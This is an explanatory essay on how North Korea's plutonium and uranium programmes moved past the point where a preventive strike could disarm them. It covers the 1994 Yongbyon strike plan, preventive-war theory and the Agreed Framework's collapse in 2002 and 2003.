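# How North Korea passed the point where it could be disarmed by force, and whether AI projects have such a point

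## Preventive force and the path to a nuclear bomb

North Korea is one of nine states with nuclear weapons, and the only one that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the 1968 agreement in which most states promise not to acquire such weapons) and then left it to build them. Its programme developed at one site, Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of the capital, Pyongyang. A single reactor there made nearly all of North Korea's plutonium. In 1994 the United States prepared a strike on Yongbyon that would have wrecked the reactor in an afternoon, but did not carry it out. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. By 2017 it had an arsenal and long-range missiles, and no government now proposes to take that arsenal away by force.

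The reactor still stands. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) shows signs that it was running at the end of 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, judged that North Korea had spent much of that year extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Bombers could probably wreck the building today much as they could have in 1994, but doing so would now achieve little, and the possible consequences are different. Much of the reason is how a country makes a bomb, and how much of that work happens where an attacker can find it.

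### From reactor to missile

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing it is the hardest part of making a bomb. Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium fuel absorbs neutrons and a little of it turns into plutonium. An American spy satellite photographed the foundations of the Yongbyon reactor in 1980, according to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), and the reactor started up in the mid-1980s. One full load of fuel could yield about 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five warheads. Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist whom North Korea let into the site several times, estimates in *Technical summary of DPRK nuclear program* (2005) that the reactor makes about 6 kilograms in a normal year, or roughly one bomb's worth. Two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished, would have made 56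 and 220 kilograms a year, together enough for about 46 bombs annually at 6 kilograms each.

A reactor is close to an ideal target for an attacker because it takes years to build, can't be moved, and gives off visible steam from its cooling tower when it is running. Alvarez (2003), who had visited the site, described a complex of about 50 square miles ringed with anti-aircraft batteries, but only a few of the buildings mattered. Outsiders also had a fair idea of the reactor's interior. According to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, most of what they knew about its layout came from North Korea's 1992 declaration to the IAEA and the inspection that followed.

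The plutonium is of no use until it is separated from the fuel. A full load is about 8,000 rods, weighing 50 tonnes. Operators move the used rods by remote control into a cooling pond next to the reactor and leave them until they are safe enough to process. Trucks then take them to a separate plant in special containers, as the institute's *Yongbyon reactor and fuel cycle* (2014) describes. Unlike the reactor and the pond, the rods can be moved, which makes them harder to track from above. In January 2003 American satellites detected trucks moving rods at Yongbyon. Wolfsthal (2003), in *Getting Back to Go*, could say only that these might be used rods leaving the pond, fresh fuel going to the reactor, or both.

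Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. At Yongbyon it happens in a shielded "canyon" 200 metres long, inside a building that Brookings describes as about two football fields in length and six storeys high. Despite the building's size, some analysts first thought it was a factory for vinalon, a synthetic fibre similar to nylon. North Korean staff told Hecker (2004), in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, that they had reprocessed all 8,000 rods in under six months of 2003. The next load went faster. According to slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022), they began unloading the reactor in April 2005, cooled the rods for about three months and claimed to have almost finished reprocessing by late August. An outsider who notices the reactor shutting down to unload therefore has perhaps four or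 five months before most of the plutonium is out of the fuel.

After that, the target is small enough to move in a van and hide in any cellar in the country. Fifty tonnes of fuel gives an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium metal. At the density the North Koreans quoted to Hecker, this is about two litres, though it would be stored in separate pieces to avoid a chain reaction. In 2004 they showed him a glass jar holding what they said were 200 grams of the metal. He could not prove that it was plutonium with the tools he had, but the jar was fairly heavy and slightly warm in an unheated building, and a radiation probe registered a count.

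Turning plutonium into a weapon takes skill but doesn't require a very large building. Conventional explosives must squeeze a hollow sphere of plutonium evenly and very fast, and explosives tests at Yongbyon in the late 1980s persuaded the first Bush administration that North Korea was working on such a design. Seismographs will detect a full nuclear test, but by then the country already has the plutonium. Finally, the device has to fit on a missile. Hecker told his hosts that a deterrent required at least the ability to make plutonium metal, build a device from it and put the device on a delivery system, and that he had seen evidence only of the metal. A missile on a mobile launcher can leave its base, so at this stage an attacker has to find the missiles before striking them.

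### The uranium route

A country can also build a bomb without a reactor, by enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the form that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. Centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at great speed, raise that share in small steps, to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for a weapon. Enrichment doesn't require a pond or a canyon, only a hall that looks much like any other from above.

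*A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a visit in November 2010, when guides showed Hecker what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. The building had been a disabled fuel-rod workshop when he visited it in February 2008, and the guides said that the conversion had begun in April 2009. Outside analysts had missed it, even though it was in the middle of one of the most closely watched sites in the world. Hecker could not confirm that the plant was fully working. At the capacity the guides quoted, and with the machines rearranged, it could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. His greatest concern was that there might be a second plant of the same size or larger somewhere else.

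### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Strategists distinguish pre-emptive from preventive attacks, as RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. It attacks preventively when the danger is further off but it would rather fight now than later, usually because the other side is getting stronger. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, and RAND considers it arguably the only unambiguous one in a century. Preventive wars are more common. The law accepts true pre-emption as self-defence but usually condemns prevention, which makes a preventive strike more politically damaging to the attacker.

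After 2001 the US government blurred the distinction by using "pre-emption" for both pre-emptive and preventive attacks, most prominently over Iraq. A strike on Yongbyon in 1994 would have been preventive. The decision to launch a preventive strike can still be urgent. As RAND points out about Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor, a distant threat may be stoppable only now because the opportunity is about to close.

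### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two governments that can see one coming ought to prefer a deal that gives each what it would expect to gain by fighting, without the destruction. They sometimes fail to find one, and *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) traces one kind of failure to the commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

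His model works like this. The rising state has some chance of winning a war now, and a better chance later. Once it is stronger it will demand whatever its new strength entitles it to, and its rival will have to give way. The most that it can offer in compensation is everything in dispute today. If even that is worth less to the rival than fighting now, the rival attacks. Formally, it attacks when

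δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the rival's cost of war, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. Neither side has to misjudge the other, or be especially aggressive. The declining state, Fearon argues, does not attack for fear of a later invasion. It fears "the peace it will have to accept". RAND defines prevention more narrowly, as an attack to avoid being attacked later, but Fearon's version seems the better fit for Korea, where much of what worried Washington was what a nuclear-armed North Korea could do short of war.

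Because states in this model bear c only once but look ahead to an endless future, very patient ones will fight over quite small shifts in power. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake. Patient states then do better by attacking if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough, but if it would destroy four tenths, the shift has to exceed 66 points. In Powell's account, large, rapid changes in power cause war, and acquiring a first nuclear weapon is about as large and rapid a change as a small state can bring about.

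Fearon makes two points that bear on North Korea. First, the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later as readily as it would now, the rising state would gain no leverage from its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to attack early. Second, a rising state may benefit from limiting the sources of its own strength, because doing so may avert an attack. Freezing a reactor is an example of such a limit.

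The theory predicts more wars than happen. Fearon himself doubts that preventive reasoning alone caused World War I, and RAND found that states often pass up opportunities for preventive war because they worry about opinion at home and their reputation abroad.

### The striker's calculation

For a government looking at someone else's reactor, the decision comes down to a comparison. It should strike only if

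s × H > C

where s is the chance that the strike stops the programme, H is the harm that it avoids by stopping it, and C is the expected cost of the war that follows. H includes the expense of the alternative. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an opponent for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in the *Online Appendix* to their own model, make a similar comparison, between the shift in power that arming would bring and the cost of preventive war. Passing the test does not make a strike wise, since a negotiated freeze might still be better.

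Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts the harm from a nuclear-armed rival at 100 units, gives a strike an 80 per cent chance of stopping the programme, and sees a 20 per cent risk of a war that would do 300 units of harm. Then s × H is 80 and C is 60, so the strike passes the test.

If, as the programme advances, the rival moves its plutonium to an unknown store, bombs will still destroy the reactor as easily as before, but the chance of stopping the programme might fall to 30 per cent. The left side then drops to 30 and the strike fails the test. A hidden centrifuge plant has the same effect.

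The harm avoided, H, is small early on, because the project may fail or its owners may give it up. If there is only an even chance of a bomb, H is 50 and the left side is 40, so the strike does not meet the condition because it is too early. H grows as the bomb gets nearer, then falls once the rival has a few weapons, since wrecking the reactor then prevents only the later ones. H is smaller at every stage if the rival can rebuild in a few years.

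The expected harm from a strike rises most at the end, once there are weapons to destroy, because missing even one may bring a nuclear reply. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, success is worth 100 units, and a reply would do 2,000 units of harm, then the expected gain is 90 units and the expected loss is 200. A 90 per cent chance of success would be excellent for most military operations, but it is far too low to justify this one.

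So there may be a period when a preventive attack is neither too early nor too late, but the attacker has trouble telling when it begins and ends. In the model in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016), a state watching a rival's nuclear programme does not attack until the bomb seems imminent. Waiting is sensible because the rival may never get the bomb, but it depends on noticing progress in time. Much of the outcome is down to chance, since the bomb sometimes comes as a surprise and the watching state may sometimes start a war over progress that the programme had not made.

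### Three meanings of the point of no return

A project passes its point of no return when outsiders can no longer stop it by force without consequences they would find unacceptable. People use the phrase for three different situations.

Force may be unable to succeed because the attacker does not know where the material is, or because the other side can rebuild faster than the attacker can bomb. In the inequality, s is then close to zero. This is rarer than it sounds, because people who say force cannot succeed usually mean only that air strikes cannot. A great power willing to invade and occupy the country might still succeed, though few governments would consider accepting the losses.

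Force may do too much harm to be worth using. The strike might well work, but C is larger than s × H. Where this point falls depends on who is striking, how much harm they will accept, and who would suffer in the war. RAND expects Israel to be readier than the United States to strike first against a major threat, because a small country with little room to retreat has more to lose by waiting. In Korea, American bombers would have carried out the strike, but most of the people within range of North Korea's guns were South Korean. Washington and Seoul could therefore agree on every fact about the reactor and still disagree about whether it was too late to strike.

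Politics may also rule out force, even when a strike makes military sense. Israel's leaders decided against a pre-emptive attack on Egypt in October 1973 because of the expected international reaction. In the first decade of the Cold War, moral revulsion at striking first weighed heavily with the Truman and Eisenhower administrations when they considered preventive war against the Soviet Union. Political obstacles are the easiest to reverse. A new government or a fresh provocation can make a strike possible again within weeks, whereas plutonium that has left a known building is very hard to find again.

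## 1989 to 1994: the plan to strike Yongbyon and why it was shelved

By the time American officials drew up a plan to bomb Yongbyon, North Korea may already have hidden some of its plutonium elsewhere. In May 1992 the North Korean government told the IAEA that it had reprocessed some damaged fuel rods two years earlier and obtained 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Inspectors visited in July and September. According to Brookings, they found evidence that the government had separated plutonium in more batches, and over a much longer period, than it had declared.

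American officials calculated that the true amount of plutonium might be five to ten kilograms, enough for one or two weapons. Robert Gallucci, who became the chief American negotiator, gave that figure in the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Confrontation with North Korea* (2003), the transcript of a panel of American and South Korean officials recalling the crisis. Nobody outside North Korea knew whether this plutonium existed, and a strike on Yongbyon could not destroy any that was stored elsewhere.

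### The first Bush administration sets force aside

By 1984 the CIA had worked out that the reactor under construction could make plutonium in quantity. Froscher (2019), who was at the agency, recounts in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that for years afterwards its analysts thought the purpose was probably civilian. By December 1991 American intelligence papers referred to a weapons programme as a fact. Two months later Robert Gates, the CIA's director, told Congress that North Korea was between a few months and a couple of years from a bomb.

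President George H. W. Bush's officials nevertheless decided against threatening force. In late 1991 Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, told South Korean and Japanese leaders not to consider "military measures", because discussing them could jeopardise the diplomacy that was just starting. *Engaging North Korea* (Wampler, 2017) includes the source of this remark, a briefing book for a White House meeting that December.

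The diplomacy looked promising. In September Bush had announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide, including those in South Korea. By the end of the year the two Koreas had promised each other not to have reprocessing or enrichment plants. According to the State Department's plan for the talks, there were also gaps in American intelligence about work at Yongbyon, and signs that North Korea might move and hide its processing equipment before letting inspectors in. Officials discussed the "nooses" they could tighten if Pyongyang stalled, but they mainly meant economic sanctions. Cheney seems to have objected to the timing more than to the principle, so he left the option open for the next administration.

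### The inspection dispute

Inspectors had two ways to find out how much plutonium North Korea had really made. They could analyse the waste from reprocessing or reconstruct the reactor's operating history from its fuel.

The IAEA first tried to inspect the nuclear waste at Yongbyon. In February 1993 it showed its governing board American satellite photographs of the site. Workers appeared to have buried an older waste store under a mound of earth, planted trees and shrubs on it, and put up a newer building nearby as a decoy. Hans Blix, the agency's director, had already asked for a "special inspection", a power the IAEA had always had but never used. He had good reason to insist, because it had emerged after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while his inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

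The board gave North Korea a month to admit the inspectors. Meanwhile, the United States and South Korea were resuming Team Spirit, a huge annual military exercise they had cancelled in 1992. The North regarded it as a rehearsal for invasion. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In June, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend the withdrawal and keep inspectors at Yongbyon. They would keep talking only if it did no reprocessing. In July the North Korean negotiator, Vice Foreign Minister Kang, discussed trading the whole plutonium programme for modern light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs. The Americans took more than a year to respond with a proposal. Gallucci explained in Frontline's *Robert Gallucci* (2003), an interview for American public television, that this was partly because someone had to find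 the five or six billion dollars the reactors would cost.

In November 1993 the US intelligence agencies put the chance that North Korea had already built one or two bombs at "better than even", though the State Department's analysts dissented. Gallucci and two colleagues later complained that the estimate offered "precision without accuracy", since nobody could know. If North Korea had already built bombs, bombing Yongbyon would have left it with those weapons.

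### Eight thousand rods

In the spring of 1994 the reactor's operators began to unload its fuel rods, of which there were about 8,000. This was the IAEA's other chance to learn what had happened in 1989 and 1990. If inspectors set aside and tagged selected rods, they could later work out where each had been in the core and how long the reactor had run on that load. The North Koreans refused to allow this and mixed up the rods as they removed them. Blix told the UN Security Council that they had destroyed the evidence of the reactor's history.

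The unloading mattered even more for the future, because the rods held enough plutonium for an estimated four to six bombs, and North Korea could start separating it after some weeks of cooling. William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, told the Senate on 17 June that the operators had no technical reason to empty the reactor then. His statement is among the papers from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense (1994), which the Pentagon has partly declassified.

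The United States broke off its talks and asked the Security Council for sanctions. The Korean War had ended in 1953 with an armistice instead of a peace treaty, and the UN had been a party to the fighting. Kang told Gallucci that UN sanctions would therefore violate the armistice and count as an act of war. In March North Korea had also threatened to turn Seoul into a sea of fire.

### The strike plan

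Perry had the Pentagon work out how to destroy Yongbyon. The plan relied on cruise missiles and F-117 stealth fighters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017). Ashton Carter, who worked on it with him as assistant secretary of defence, said in Frontline's *Ashton Carter* (2003) that long-range bombers could also have carried out the strike. All the weapons were conventional. Planners went through the site building by building, including the reactor, the fuel factory, the reprocessing plant and a larger reactor under construction, and calculated where a precision bomb would have to land to destroy each one.

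The main technical worry was that graphite in the reactor's core could catch fire and spread radioactive material downwind, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986. Ashton Carter and Perry were confident they could prevent this. They also expected very little trouble hitting the targets. Perry said in Frontline's *William Perry* (2003) that there was "no question that it could be done".

The American officials who considered striking Yongbyon did not expect a strike to end North Korea's nuclear programme. Ashton Carter aimed to bury the plutonium and set the programme back by many years. Robert Gallucci said of using force, "No one thought that this would stop the North Korean nuclear weapons program." In his account, the purpose would have been to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to negotiations. The two accounts are compatible. Without its reactor and reprocessing plant, North Korea could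 have made no more plutonium for years, but it would have kept its scientists, its designs and whatever it had hidden since 1990.

The plan was also getting harder to carry out. By 19 May 1994, American newspapers were reporting that IAEA inspectors had confirmed the unloading of the reactor's fuel rods, and by mid-June the rods were in the cooling pond. Ashton Carter later recalled, incorrectly, that they were still in the reactor that June, where bombs could have entombed them. A strike would have had to deal with the pond as well, or destroy the reprocessing plant so that North Korea could not process the fuel until it had built another. The opportunity also would not last. In 2003, when the same rods caused a second crisis, Perry and Carter wrote in The New York Times' *The Crisis Last Time* that once North Korea had extracted the plutonium, it could move it anywhere.

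### Artillery and the price of a war

North Korea's probable retaliation deterred Perry. By Ashton Carter's account, North Korea kept about a million men near the border, with thousands of artillery pieces trained on Seoul and Scud missiles aimed at the rest of South Korea. Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border. In his Senate statement, Perry said the Pentagon's main concerns about this army included its overwhelming advantage in the number of guns and its ability to start a large offensive with little warning. Even if such an army is certain to lose a war, it can do terrible damage to a city in the first hours, before anyone has time to silence its guns.

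American commanders were sure that North Korea would lose a war. Ashton Carter thought that US and South Korean forces would destroy the North's army within a few weeks and its government soon afterwards, but that the fighting would cause "many, many tens of thousands of deaths".

The most quoted figures are more precise and come from *The Two Koreas*, a history by the former *Washington Post* correspondent Don Oberdorfer. It reports an American estimate of about 52,000 US and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. Pentagon documents from those months are too heavily redacted to confirm or refute the estimate. Casualties include the wounded, so it does not necessarily conflict with Ashton Carter's. It excludes civilians and assumes a full-scale war, which a strike might not have started. Even if the chance of such a war was only one in five (an invented figure), the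 expected number of military casualties from a strike would have been more than 100,000.

Much therefore depended on how likely North Korea was to retaliate, and the two men most involved in the plan disagreed about how to handle the uncertainty. Ashton Carter would have warned Pyongyang in advance that attacking the South would mean the end of its government, and left the choice to its ruler, Kim Il-sung. Attacking the South would have been suicidal, so Carter saw the strike as calling a bluff. He admitted that nobody could promise the president that North Korea was bluffing, but said in 2003 that he had considered the risk worth taking and still did. Perry thought a strike would quite likely set off a conventional war, possibly an invasion. In 2017 he agreed that North Korea's leaders were not suicidal, but this did not reassure him much, because they might respond with a limited attack,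 the fighting might grow, and a government that was losing anyway would have little reason to hold back.

### What South Korea objected to

South Korea's government did not want a war on any terms. In April 1994 its defence minister, Rhee Byong-tae, told Perry in Seoul that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out". According to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that collects declassified documents, he thought it would be a hundred times worse than the Korean War, which had caused two million casualties. Perry assured him that the United States would not start a war.

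The Cato Institute, an American think tank, credits the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, with stopping an attack by refusing to commit "even a single soldier". Kim's foreign minister, Han Sung-joo, told the Nautilus panel that half-truths and myths had grown up around June 1994, and that some former politicians liked to take credit for personally halting a strike. Daniel Poneman, who handled nuclear non-proliferation at the White House, had taken notes on all the presidential phone calls and recalled none in which Clinton decided to attack. He added that the Americans had not formally consulted Seoul about the strike, because Perry never proposed it and raising it would only have caused hysteria.

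The objections South Korean officials did make were to the preparations for war. In January Han spent an hour urging Vice President Al Gore to delay sending Patriot anti-missile batteries, because he feared they would upset the talks. General Gary Luck, who commanded US forces in Korea and had asked for the missiles, told Washington that good relations with Seoul mattered more than getting them immediately. They arrived only after the "sea of fire" threat. Kim Young-sam was also alarmed by American plans to evacuate civilians, which his security adviser, Chung Chung-wook, said would have had an immediate and drastic effect on the economy. A Pentagon memorandum of 23 June put the number of people who might need to leave at about 83,000, most of them in Seoul.

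### The meeting of 16 June

On 16 June 1994 Clinton met his senior advisers in the Cabinet Room to decide how many troops to send to South Korea. Perry presented three options for preparing in case North Korea responded to sanctions by attacking. None of them was a strike on Yongbyon. He argued that casualties would depend heavily on how ready the defenders were.

Reinforcement was also risky, because North Korea might take it for the start of an invasion and attack first. Luck compared the problem to a seesaw, on which adding too much weight could cause the war that the troops were supposed to prevent. The same day, he heard that a large build-up was imminent and telephoned James Laney, the US ambassador in Seoul, in some agitation. Both men had known of the plan but not that anyone was about to carry it out, and nobody had yet arranged for civilians to leave. They cabled Washington to object.

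Former President Jimmy Carter phoned from Pyongyang during the briefing. He had decided to go after a long talk with Laney in May, and he travelled as a private citizen, though with briefings from the administration and Clinton's cautious consent. Carter told Gallucci that Kim Il-sung was willing to freeze the programme and keep the inspectors in place if the United States would return to talks. Carter added that he was about to announce this on CNN.

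Some of those present were annoyed that a former president was making policy for them on television. They accepted the offer anyway, but added the condition that North Korea not refuel and restart the reactor, and North Korea soon agreed.

We can only guess why Kim made the offer. Han believed Kim was responding to the American show of force and to a message from China that he could not count on its veto in the Security Council. Poneman pointed out that Russia had also said it would not honour its old defence treaty with the North. He thought the pressure worked because Jimmy Carter's visit gave Kim a way to back down without losing face. He added that Clinton had been concerned throughout the crisis with giving Kim such a way out, and that earlier visits, including one by the evangelist Billy Graham, had been attempts to do so.

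### How close it came

Perry and Ashton Carter later gave the impression that an attack had been near. In an article quoted in Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, they wrote that they had readied plans to strike the nuclear site and to mobilise hundreds of thousands of troops for the war that would probably have followed. In *The New York Times* they wrote that the country had come to "the brink of war".

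Clinton received a full briefing from his military commanders in May, but by Poneman's account the strike was never formally proposed. Poneman told the panel that Perry reviewed the plan with his commanders shortly before the June meeting and decided not to put it forward because the risk of retaliation was too great and a diplomatic solution still seemed possible. Perry says he never rejected the plan but "set it off to the side" until other means had failed.

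Four agendas for meetings of the National Security Council's senior members between March and June 1994 list intelligence, diplomacy, sanctions and coordination with Seoul, but no strike. This is consistent with what Perry and Poneman said, though too much of the rest is blacked out for the agendas to settle the question alone. They also make it hard to accept the Cato Institute's claim that the administration wanted war, which rests on one official's memory that colleagues were "crestfallen" when Jimmy Carter obtained the freeze.

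War was more likely than the planned strike on Yongbyon. The United States was gathering votes for sanctions that North Korea had called an act of war, and was preparing to send troops whose arrival the North might misread. Gallucci thought this course would most likely, though not inevitably, have led to the use of force. Perry said he and his colleagues had been willing to risk a war but not to start one. If fighting had begun that summer, the cause would probably have been a miscalculation over sanctions or reinforcements, and an American raid on Yongbyon would have come after the war had started.

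Perry told Kim Dae-jung, who became South Korea's president in 1998, that the allies would "undoubtedly win" a war. The remark is often quoted as evidence of American confidence in 1994, but he made it later. The headline of *Perry*, the National Security Archive's posting about that conversation, includes his more sobering comment that "War Involves Many Casualties".

### The Agreed Framework

Kim Il-sung died in July, but the talks continued under his son, Kim Jong-il. On 21 October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva. It was a political agreement, not a treaty, so it did not need Senate approval. Froscher reproduces most of the text, and its most interesting part is the order of the steps.

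| Stage | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the two unfinished reactors, with IAEA monitoring | |
| Within three months | Reduces barriers to trade and investment | Begin deliveries of heavy oil and reduce barriers to trade and investment |
| Until the first new reactor is ready | Keeps the freeze and helps to store the used fuel safely | Build up to 500,000 tons of oil a year |
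| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Accounts fully for its past plutonium | Complete a significant part of the new reactors |
| On completion, with a target of 2003 | Finishes dismantling the old reactors and related plants | Provide light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts |

The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. North Korea would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the used fuel would eventually be moved elsewhere or disposed of without reprocessing. Japan and South Korea agreed to pay for most of the reactors, while the United States paid for most of the oil.

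The two governments tried to get round the commitment problem by dividing the bargain into stages, with each side holding something back. North Korea would keep its old reactors standing until the new ones were finished, and the Americans and their partners would withhold the new reactors' essential nuclear parts until inspectors had a full account of the missing plutonium. The drawback was that the dispute over the plutonium, which had started the crisis, stayed unresolved for years.

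The agreement also gave inspectors no new right to search the rest of the country. It restricted uranium enrichment only indirectly, through North Korea's promise to take steps to implement the 1991 declaration with the South. Gallucci said his team had seen the danger but had not thought it could negotiate a stricter deal. When senators asked him in 1995 whether North Korea could cheat, he said it could, and that it would probably do so with centrifuges.

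### Was it the best chance?

Many in Congress thought that Clinton had given in to blackmail. D'Amato (1994) complained in *President Clinton's Korea Policy*, a Senate speech given a few days after Jimmy Carter's visit, that a former president had caused the abrupt collapse of a major American effort. John McCain, another Republican senator, told Gallucci that he would use force, if necessary, rather than accept such a deal. Gallucci disagreed but respected the answer. When he asked other critics how they would stop the programme if talks failed, he never got a clear reply. Perry found that the fiercest opponents mostly hoped to bring down the North Korean government through economic pressure. He thought this would take years even if it worked, and that North Korea would have its bombs by then.

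McCain's position is stronger than its critics usually allow. In June 1994 almost all of North Korea's known plutonium was still inside used fuel, at one site, in buildings that American aircraft could certainly destroy. North Korea had not tested a bomb, Russia had disowned their defence treaty, and China was wavering. These conditions were unlikely to improve for an attacker. The Washington Examiner's *The time a US president considered bombing a nuclear facility* says Clinton "blinked", although it concedes that nobody can know whether a strike would have ended North Korea's ambitions or hardened them.

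Even the best chance to disarm North Korea by force was a poor one. A strike could not have reached the plutonium that North Korea was suspected of hiding, perhaps enough for two bombs, and it would have given the government a strong reason to use it. Inspectors would almost certainly have had to leave, so outsiders would have known less about any attempt to rebuild. The strike might also have started a war in which most of the dead would have been South Korean. Clinton's officials had an alternative in the freeze, which McCain thought worthless but which stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years.

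The agreement's defenders sometimes exaggerate what it prevented. Gallucci says that without it North Korea would have had more than 100 weapons by 2003, while Ashton Carter says several tens. The small reactor alone, making about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, would have brought the total to perhaps 15. Both larger figures depend on North Korea finishing the bigger reactors, which it might not have managed.

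A successful strike would have dealt with the rods better than the freeze did. It might have buried them or destroyed the only known plant that could process them. Under the agreement, American technicians sealed the rods in canisters and left them at Yongbyon, monitored by IAEA inspectors whom North Korea could expel at any time. The rods still held enough plutonium for about five bombs, and the plant that could extract it was still standing nearby.

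## 2002 to 2006: the plutonium leaves the known site and the first test follows

The freeze broke down in December 2002 over uranium, which the Agreed Framework had barely covered. North Korea was then free to extract the plutonium from the rods in the pond.

### The uranium accusation

By 2002 the agreement was in trouble. The first of the new reactors was about five years late, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, so the full inspections that depended on it were still about three years away. That January, President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran. NTI, an American nuclear security group, reports that the speech made Pyongyang more reluctant to admit inspectors.

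That summer American intelligence agencies told the government that North Korea was building a plant to enrich uranium. The plant might produce enough for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Bush's officials had been preparing to offer North Korea a broad deal. Instead they sent James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, to confront the North Koreans about the plant. On 4 October he met Kang Sok-ju, who had negotiated with Gallucci nine years earlier.

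All eight members of Kelly's delegation concluded that Kang had admitted to the programme. One of them, Charles Pritchard, concedes in his memoir that there was no "precise, irrefutable statement". None of the officials spoke Korean, and they had their interpreters reconstruct Kang's words afterwards. These details come from *Diplomacy Delayed Is Not Diplomacy Denied*, Leon Sigal's review of the memoir, published by the Arms Control Association. Sigal, who has long argued for negotiating with North Korea, thinks Kang was offering to discuss the programme in return for recognition and a promise of non-aggression. Kelly told a reporter that the North Koreans had suggested something "generally along these lines", but his instructions forbade him to negotiate.

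In January 2004 a North Korean vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, told Hecker's group that his country had no uranium programme, and no equipment or scientists for one. Selig Harrison, an American journalist, argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* that Bush's officials had used sketchy data to present a worst case as a certainty. The centrifuge hall that Hecker saw in 2010 makes Kim's denial very hard to believe, since nobody builds such a plant from nothing in a year and a half, but the hall doesn't show how far the work had got by 2002.

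In November the United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, which Sigal says were the only American commitment Washington had been keeping faithfully. North Korea said this broke the agreement and blamed the Americans for its "collapse", the Arms Control Association reported. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, Bush believed that the United States had kept its side and North Korea had not.

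On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen plants, and by 31 December the IAEA's inspectors had left, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. On 10 January 2003 North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with effect from the next day, arguing that only one day remained of the notice it had given in 1993. It publicly promised to use its reactor only for peaceful purposes such as electricity, but one of its diplomats privately told Bill Richardson, the governor of New Mexico, that the withdrawal was "just tactics" to improve its bargaining position, according to Richardson's memoir as cited in Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2003*.

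Bush's officials saw no reason to keep paying for an agreement that North Korea was breaking. But the fuel rods in the pond could be used to make a bomb within months, while the uranium plant was still years from producing one.

### The pond empties

At the start of 2003 outsiders knew exactly where the rods were: under water next to the reactor, in 400 steel canisters that American technicians had finished filling only in June 2000. On 6 February, in *A Scary Thought* in The Wall Street Journal, Ashton Carter, William Perry and John Shalikashvili, a retired general who had headed the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that for eight years precision bombs could have buried the rods there. By then there were news reports that trucks were taking the rods away, and the three men feared that the rods were going to some of North Korea's many caves.

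Carter and Perry had already warned in The New York Times on 19 January that North Korea could separate enough plutonium for about five bombs within weeks and then move it anywhere.

Fuel rods are harder to hide than separated plutonium, partly because of their radiation. Hecker judged that storing 8,000 of them anywhere but in the pond would have been a serious health hazard. Separated plutonium gives off mainly alpha radiation, which a glass jar stops.

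The North Koreans told Hecker that they had trucked rods to the reprocessing plant every day and run it around the clock from mid-January to the end of June. At a steady pace they would have been halfway through around the beginning of April, when American troops were advancing on Baghdad. Bombing the pond and the plant would therefore have hit most of the plutonium in February but very little by June.

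Nobody in Washington could follow this as it happened. In March an analyst complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Activity Seen at N. Korean Nuclear Plant* that the government had admitted the rods were moving and then said nothing more. In April North Korean officials told an American delegation that they had reprocessed all the rods, though in a South Korean ambassador's version, reported by the Arms Control Association, they had "nearly completed" the work. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, few people believed the claim at the time, although signs of some reprocessing appeared later.

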